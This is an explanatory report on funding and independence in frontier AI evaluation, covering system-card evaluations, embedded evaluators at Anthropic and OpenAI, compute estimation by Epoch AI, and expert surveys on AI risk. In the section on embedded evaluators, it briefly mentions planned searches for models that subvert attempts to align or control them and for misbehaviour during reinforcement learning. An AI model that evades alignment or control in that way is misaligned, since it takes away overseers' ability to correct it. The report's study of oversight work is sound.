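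### Who ran the tests in 75 system cards

The most direct evidence on who pays comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It traces every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% (about 353) were internal, meaning that developers ran them on their own models. Others ran at most 166, or roughly two per system card.

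The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. This concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce, according to the paper.

Some concentration would occur even if funders gave money at random, so the observed concentration has to be compared with chance. Suppose ten funders made 20 grants to evaluators. If each grant came from a funder picked at random, the average funder would make two grants, but the funder with the most grants would usually have four or five. Five grants from one funder would therefore be no evidence of concentration beyond chance, but ten would be strong evidence, because random picks would almost never give one funder that many.

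Ruling out luck as the cause of the concentration doesn't show much, because foundations differ enormously in size and in how much they care about AI, so we would expect some to make more grants than others. If a few funders support most of the outside evaluators, several evaluators could lose income at once when one funder changes its priorities. The risks those funders worry about will probably also get more tests than other risks.

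The map includes only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. An evaluator with an undisclosed developer contract will look less dependent on developers than it is. Undisclosed donors could make the concentration figure too high or too low, depending on whether they are new funders or the same few already on the map.

Developers also choose what goes into a system card. Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers have used "somewhat scary capability results" to their advantage, partly by choosing which findings to feature. The map would miss any outside test that the developer left out of the system card, and most tests that outsiders ran after release. The 68% is a share of tests rather than of money or effort, so it can't show whether outsiders did a third of the work or much less.

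Some tests also have more than one payer. In 2024 the UK and US government institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their tests included LAB-Bench, on biology research, and Cybench, on cybersecurity, both of which the foundation Open Philanthropy says it funded. The foundation had paid for the questions, the governments paid the testers, and the developers supplied the models. Listing only the organisations that ran the tests would leave out the foundation, which had a say in what the tests measured.

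### Who tests for social impacts

Outsiders do more of the serious evaluation of bias, privacy, environmental costs and working conditions than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations from outside sources, and included interviews with developers. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and they covered bias and environmental impact less over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

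Many of those 248 evaluations would probably not appear in a map based on system cards. The 68% figure therefore describes the evidence developers present at release and understates how much testing outsiders do overall.

More money for outsiders would fill only some of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found. An outsider with enough funding can test a public model for bias, but only the developer can report authoritatively on where the training data came from, who moderated the content, or what the infrastructure cost. In the interviews, developers said they gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped customers adopt the product or a rule required them. The obstacles are outsiders' lack of access and developers' lack of incentive, as they were for incidents inside companies.

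### Foundations and individual donors

METR says on its website that it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled philanthropic funds. METR lists its supporters but not the amounts they gave.

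According to its donation page, METR also turns down gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This closes a loophole, since employees often own shares in their company and would lose money if an evaluation hurt it. The policy also leaves METR with fewer potential donors. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree.

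METR receives money from two public bodies. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, pays it for technical assistance on assessing loss-of-control risks, which METR describes as a small part of its income. The UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the International AI Safety Report, is among METR's donors. Because of these ties, agreement among the institute, METR and the Safety Report is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

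The largest philanthropic figure is less well documented. It comes from Longterm Wiki, which uses AI to check its entries and cites a LessWrong analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety. By this account, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made $28 million of these grants in 2024, and 68% of the money, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Some of that paid for building benchmarks rather than testing any particular model.

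Donors sometimes pay for work that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes a $200,000 grant to the nonprofit Apart Research for a six-month project. Apart would test for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office, ahead of an August deadline for enforcing the EU AI Act. A second grant supports similar work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The AI Office itself pays METR for help with a different kind of risk. The grants give the AI Office evidence it might not otherwise have had in time, but they also give the charity some influence over which risks a public regulator can measure.

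Grants also end. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a series of audits of automated systems in the Global South, carried out by small teams on modest budgets. The auditors found significant problems in every system they examined, such as misleading headline metrics and bias that remained after protected characteristics were removed. No law or funding condition required any of the audits. Each happened because a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme "chose, once, to pay for scrutiny". The paper concludes that cost doesn't explain why such audits are rare. That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from audits that all found a funder, but some evaluations are missing because nobody has a duty to commission them, not because money is short.

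### Developers as customers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it. They will probably cost much more than testers who get a finished model for a few days.

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership, which covers red-teaming, tests of safeguards and assessments of *alignment*, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in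 *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, but that neither was available.

Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, about ten times what Open Philanthropy apparently spent on evaluations and benchmarks in 2024. The comparison is rough because the billion is an expected investment in capacity, not a fee for testing Anthropic's models. But if developers keep spending on this scale, the companies being evaluated could soon provide more of the field's money than philanthropies do.

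OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is to spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

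Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz commented in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest shows how quickly an evaluator could become part of the company it evaluates.

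METR's policy rules out payment from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't have paid for its assessment. For the other evaluators, it would matter whether OpenAI covers the staff costs and what else they sell. Apollo offers a product called Watcher, and Transluce offers one called Docent for analysing what AI agents do. AI developers are natural customers for such tools, so an evaluator with a product to sell could have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a developer, even if the developer pays nothing for the evaluation.

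New laws will probably increase demand for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for designation as independent verifiers, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. A legal duty prevents a company from skipping an audit, but it does less to protect the auditor if the company still chooses whom to hire, because an auditor known for harsh findings could lose the next contract.

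Developers can also pool their money, as in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Pooling makes an evaluator less dependent on any single company, but the companies share an interest in avoiding findings that would hurt all of them, such as evidence that a common safeguard doesn't work. How much a pool protects evaluators' independence depends on who decides where the money goes.

### Governments as testers and funders

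Governments pay for evaluations by employing testers, hiring contractors and giving grants. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues treat these as separate ways to develop a test, alongside development by the AI companies.

The UK mostly employs its own testers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the group the institute has built since November 2023 as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies' pre-release tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

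Government testers don't lose revenue when they criticise a developer, but they depend on ministers, who set their budgets and may also want AI companies to invest in the country. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

Governments also differ in how much control they have over joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute, the network's only African member, wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models itself. Its staff were credited as co-authors, but that doesn't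 show that Kenya could have repeated the exercise without the UK and Singapore, which led it.

The table brings together the main payments. The amounts aren't directly comparable, because some cover a single project and others cover years of work.

| Payer | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Accenture's evaluation work | Capacity for embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion expected from each over five years |
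| Open Philanthropy | Various organisations | Evaluations and benchmarks | About $19 million in 2024 |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | Manipulation tests for the European AI Office | $200,000 for six months |
| European AI Office | METR | Advice on assessing loss-of-control risks | "A small part" of METR's income |
| Foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute | METR | Donations | Not listed by METR |

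### What counts as independent

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on what they find. A developer could still pay an ordinary fee for an evaluation that meets these conditions.

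Anthropic set out its own standard a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named METR, Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as its evaluators.

Accenture isn't financially dependent on Anthropic in the usual sense, because it is so large that it could probably do without Anthropic's money fairly easily. But it seems to fail the open letter's condition about other business. Stanciuc reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could make that service harder to sell. These activities may give Accenture more of a commercial interest in the result than the evaluation fee does.

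METR easily passes the financial tests, but it too relies on developers for access. Adan and colleagues offer a stricter definition that takes this into account. Evaluators are independent if they can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue the work over time. Adan and colleagues applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test but didn't control the resources behind it were at most partially independent.

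They code a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will while it runs, and credits from a provider as only partly so. By that rule, the donations METR receives would support its independence more than its free model access does. The rule is reasonable for a single project but probably too generous to grants over a longer period. A foundation that can't cancel a two-year grant can still decline to renew it, so an evaluator that wants a renewal has a reason to study what the foundation cares about.

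Evaluators with several kinds of income are the hardest to classify. According to its *Support us* page, Epoch AI, for example, takes donations, charges partners at least as much as industry consultants would, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

The share of an evaluator's income that comes from a developer shows how much the evaluator could lose by displeasing that developer, but not who paid for a particular test. Imagine an evaluator that receives $4 million a year in grants and $1 million in fees from a developer. Calling it 80% independent would be misleading. If the fees paid for a test of the developer's latest model, the developer funded that test entirely. If a grant paid for it, the evaluator could still lose a fifth of its income by publishing a harsh result.

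There is very little direct evidence on how often such pressure changes findings in AI evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term *evaluator capture* for the risk that income from the companies under evaluation makes an evaluator less useful to everyone else. It simulates this risk by making the evaluator a company whose income comes from submission fees and funders. Capture affected market concentration in one direction in 30 runs with simple decision rules and in the opposite direction in two runs with language models, so the results are too unstable to support a conclusion about real evaluators.

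Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Some of the 48 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they are proposing rules for their own employers. Disclosure would be most useful alongside each published result, because different tests by the same evaluator can have different funders. METR already promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to mitigate.

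## Compute tracking: how estimates are made and who pays

Computing power, or *compute*, is one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can measure without much help from the companies, because anyone can buy satellite photographs of data centres and read chipmakers' accounts. Outside evaluators, by contrast, need a developer's permission to test a model before release. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, produces many of the public compute estimates, and nearly all the donations it lists come from one foundation.

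### What compute shows about risk

Models trained with more compute have tended to score higher on benchmarks. Epoch AI calls training compute a "useful proxy" for capability, and says this is one reason regulators use it to pick out models that need attention. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, but can't get a benchmark score until the model is finished. Data centres can be tracked even earlier, because the largest take about two years to build.

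The link between compute and capability is loose, though. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* adds that this comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

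Risk depends on a model's safeguards and who uses it as well as on its capability, so even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't measure risk. A developer can also add or remove safeguards with very little compute. Data centre capacity is a less direct measure than capability, because a company can use the same chips to train new models or to answer customers' questions. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, so a doubling of its capacity could mean more powerful models, more customers or some of both.

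### Two ways to calculate training compute

One method counts the operations. A language model's *parameters* are the numbers it adjusts during training, and a *token* is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

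training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Training on the same data twice would double the total. *Mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A developer that publishes only the total parameter count for such a model leaves out a number needed for the estimate.

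The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30–50% for large runs because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the formula to ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model. OpenAI disclosed that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 86,400 seconds a day, a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

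OpenAI disclosed the chip-days but not the utilisation, which Epoch AI had to assume. Assuming 50% utilisation would raise the estimate by two-thirds, to 1.35 × 10²². Epoch AI also had to assume how precisely the chips stored each number, because chips run faster at lower precision. For MedBERT, a small medical model, the estimate could vary fourfold depending on the precision and the use of the chip's faster circuits. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information to do so.

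### When developers withhold the inputs

Epoch AI gives each entry in its model database one of three confidence labels, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate is labelled Confident if every input is published or if only the utilisation is missing.

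GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a Speculative estimate, because its training time and hardware come from second-hand reports. The central figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶, so GPT-4 could be far below or far above the EU threshold. The compute estimate may be more certain than the label suggests, because the label reflects the least certain of the estimates for compute, parameter count and dataset size.

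When even second-hand reports are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. The estimate is the median across the benchmarks. To test the method, the researchers hid the known compute of some models and tried to recover it. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

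The method also tends to overestimate the compute used for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. It assumes that more compute brings higher scores, a relationship many people want to study, so using these estimates as evidence for it would be circular. Epoch AI therefore marks the estimates in its data and tells users to leave them out of such analyses.

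Compute tracking already relied heavily on guesswork by mid-2025, when Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure for one, Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate and were listed because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. Epoch suspected that another 22 models were below the threshold but couldn't rule them out.

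Regulators need counts of models above a compute threshold to decide how many staff to hire. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 released models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, so an office that hired for 165 models could face nearly twice as many.

Training compute is often hardest to estimate for the largest models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than twice as much. That figure is an outsider's guess, but there has quite likely been a larger run than Grok 4's.

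### From satellite images to chip counts

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and sometimes luck. While looking for one of Meta's data centres, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits provide some missing details, since diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity.

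Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can support. The researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans and apply a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The formula gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling for these towers, which is close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

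For other sites, the formula's estimates were between 77% and 118% of reference values from another method. Epoch AI tuned the formula using the reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Overall, it expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling for another and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

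Converting a site's power into compute requires another guess, about which chips it uses. Compute is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power needed for each H100 at about 1,450 watts, including servers and networking. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. A 100 MW site could therefore hold 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 121,000 H100s. The images can't show which chips are inside, so the researchers usually infer this from what the owner was buying at the time.

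In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its assessment of the chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. Its *AI data centers updates* shows the site's estimated compute falling from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Anyone who cited the earlier compute estimate that week used a figure almost twice as high as the new one.

### The latest estimates and their users

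Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the main growth rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. The table combines these with figures from the data centre list, which covers 99 sites.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5× a year | 90% interval of 4× to 6× |
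| Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5× a year | Signs of a further slowdown, not statistically significant |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | About 80% of such estimates within a factor of 1.4 |
| Share of the world's AI compute on the data centre list | 46% | 90% interval of 30% to 79% |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million |
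| Google DeepMind's compute, end of 2025 | 1.58 million H100-equivalents | 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic's compute, end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100-equivalents | 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million |

Small differences in growth rates produce large differences in forecasts. Over four years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by 256, and growth of 6× multiplies it by about 1,300. Rankings can also change with small errors or a different measure. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 has since overtaken it, but the gap is well within the usual error. The Amazon site ranks only third by compute because its chips do less work per watt.

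The estimates for developers depend on what the companies disclose. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time, and it said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch called this figure "potentially-biased" and widened the error range. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small to investors, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which would suggest an even lower figure. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain why Anthropic's spending was so low relative to its estimated capacity.

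Many aggregators reuse these numbers. Epoch AI (2026) lists the AI Index, the International AI Safety Report, the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* and the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast among the works that cite it. The website Globaia's AI dashboard plots Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Globaia's *The Build-out* states of its data centre tracker that "every figure is Epoch AI's". Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest training runs from Epoch AI's model database.

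A study that looks like an independent check may use Epoch AI's data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as a "layer of independent verification" of what companies publish. The images are independent of the companies, but the study draws on Epoch AI's data centre project, and its author worked on that project.

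### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. As of November 2026, the stated amounts added up to $50.1 million.

| Donor | Stated amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | Mostly general support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
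| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Pilot for a set of open mathematical problems |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about 96% of the total. Its largest grant was $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. Epoch AI already depended on the foundation before that grant, without which the foundation's share would still be 92%. Other grants include $6.9 million in 2023, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $2.74 million in March 2026 for the data centre tracker.

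The tracker grant is a fairly good example of funding expanding coverage. In January 2026, Epoch AI wrote that larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries. By November the list included several Chinese sites. Each further gain in coverage may cost more, though. Between September and December the list grew from 86 sites to 99, but its estimated share of the world's AI compute rose only from 44% to 46%, partly because total compute was also growing. Epoch AI calculates that share using its own estimate of global chip sales, so an error in that estimate would also distort the coverage figure.

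Coefficient Giving uses Epoch AI's data but doesn't sell AI models. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, told Epoch AI that the foundation often used numbers from its reports to analyze AI timelines, and this analysis informs the foundation's grants. The foundation therefore has a good reason to want accurate figures. But an estimate of faster progress could also make grants for AI work, including those to Epoch AI, look more urgent. There is no sign that this has changed any published number, and deliberate distortion would be risky because the data and methods are open.

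The 96% is a share of listed donations only. It leaves out smaller gifts, the undisclosed sum from Schmidt Sciences and all client fees. The clients include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, the EU AI Office and the UK government. Epoch AI names them and describes its work for them but doesn't publish the fees.

Fees seem to have been a small part of Epoch AI's budget in 2025, though the accounts allow only a rough estimate. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators that year, and the listed donations come to just under $10 million, which would leave only about $350,000 for everything else. That seems very little for 13 commissioned projects, one of which was a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems for OpenAI, so the two figures probably count income differently.

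A client can matter even if it pays little. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on whether AI could keep growing at its current pace until 2030. The researchers looked for obstacles in the supply of compute, power and data, and concluded that each could probably be overcome. That conclusion was convenient for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is spending heavily on data centres. It may be correct, but readers should know who commissioned the report.

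Epoch AI's rules partly address this. When choosing clients, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" and whether the work will be public, with exceptions for sensitive work such as advice to governments. After admitting that it told contributors to its FrontierMath benchmark about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, Epoch also committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. The rules on independence are criteria for choosing projects, which is a weaker commitment than a published contract term.

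Epoch AI says that gains on its semiconductor and AI stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, because an AI boom would raise both the demand for its data and the salaries it has to pay. But it also gives Epoch a stake in chip companies, and investors read its chip estimates. Publishing the size of the holdings would help readers judge how much this matters.

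### Checks on a dominant source

Commercial analysts are an alternative source, but comparing their data with Epoch AI's would provide only a limited check. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on the firm's count of more than 350 campuses above 100 MW that companies have announced since early 2021. Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, so a comparison would mostly show how many announcements never become buildings. Epoch AI also takes some of its assumptions about cooling overheads from the Uptime Institute and from SemiAnalysis, another research firm, so an error in those would affect both sets of figures.

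Governments can require companies to report their compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will.

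Like the EU's incident reports, these go to officials, but they could still be a useful check on public estimates. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which anyone could compare with Epoch AI's list. The comparison would show whether the estimates put models on the right side of the threshold, but not how far off the figures were. It would need care, because the Act counts all the compute used in training, while Epoch AI records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) separately.

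The cheapest way to check the estimates would be for companies to publish the figures themselves, but companies have been disclosing less. The average transparency score in the AI Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. These scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Some of the drop may come from changes to the project, which added new questions and assessed companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

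Suppliers sometimes disclose information that their customers don't. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI used this figure to test its estimate for Anthropic, the largest outside user of those chips. If Trainium2 accounted for half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, the company would have been using about 58% of the deployed chips, which Epoch AI considered plausible.

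## Expert surveys: who is asked, who answers and who pays

AI risk reports mostly rely on asking experts about things that can't be observed directly, such as the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040. Survey organisers don't need AI companies' permission to contact researchers, because researchers' email addresses are printed on their papers, but most of the people they contact don't answer.

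### Surveys, panels, tournaments and platforms

In a survey of researchers, the organisers define a group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and invite its members to answer once. If they repeat the survey, a partly different set of people replies. The organisers of a standing panel recruit a group and survey the same people repeatedly. In a forecasting tournament, participants make forecasts over a fixed period and often compete for prizes. A prediction platform such as Metaculus is open to anyone who registers, and users can change their forecasts at any time. Such a platform has no response rate because there is no list of people to invite.

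All four produce primary measurements of opinion, not of risk. For example, the finding that the median respondent saw a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction is a measurement of what respondents believed. Concluding from it that the risk of extinction is 5% can be wrong even if the survey was flawless, since a whole profession can be mistaken about the future.

The results also depend heavily on who takes part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk.

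### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the most recent with published results. For that survey, the group collected about 21,800 names from papers at six leading AI venues and found 18,459 working email addresses. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

The surveyors first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money was much more likely to answer, so they then offered $50 to everyone. They also sent several reminders. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about catastrophe would have no special reason to reply.

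Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

The response rate has fallen with each published wave, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Response rates for official surveys have fallen too. Some higher rates elsewhere are less impressive than they look. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a 40% completion rate for a survey at three AI conferences, but the organisers approached attendees in person and counted only those who had already agreed to take part.

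Grace and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Both also fund Epoch AI, and neither sells AI models. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace writes that funding for this kind of work "has been easy to find" and that payments to respondents came to about $100,000.

The results of the 2024 survey are very late. In an October 2025 FAQ, Grace described them as "coming soon", and in May 2026 that FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. The group hasn't given a reason. A lack of money seems unlikely, given what Grace says about funding, though a small team can have enough money to pay respondents and still lack the time to analyse their answers.

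### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, lists $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, or about $45,000 a month. The institute planned to run LEAP for three years, so the panel will need other money to finish. LEAP had reached its eighth wave by spring 2026, with no sign of a pause for lack of funds.

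LEAP's experts are a different group from AI Impacts' respondents, all of whom had published at a leading AI venue. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A headline about what "AI experts" think could therefore describe machine-learning researchers if it is based on AI Impacts' survey, but mostly people in other professions if it is based on LEAP's.

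The panel's first results showed wide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies had predicted.

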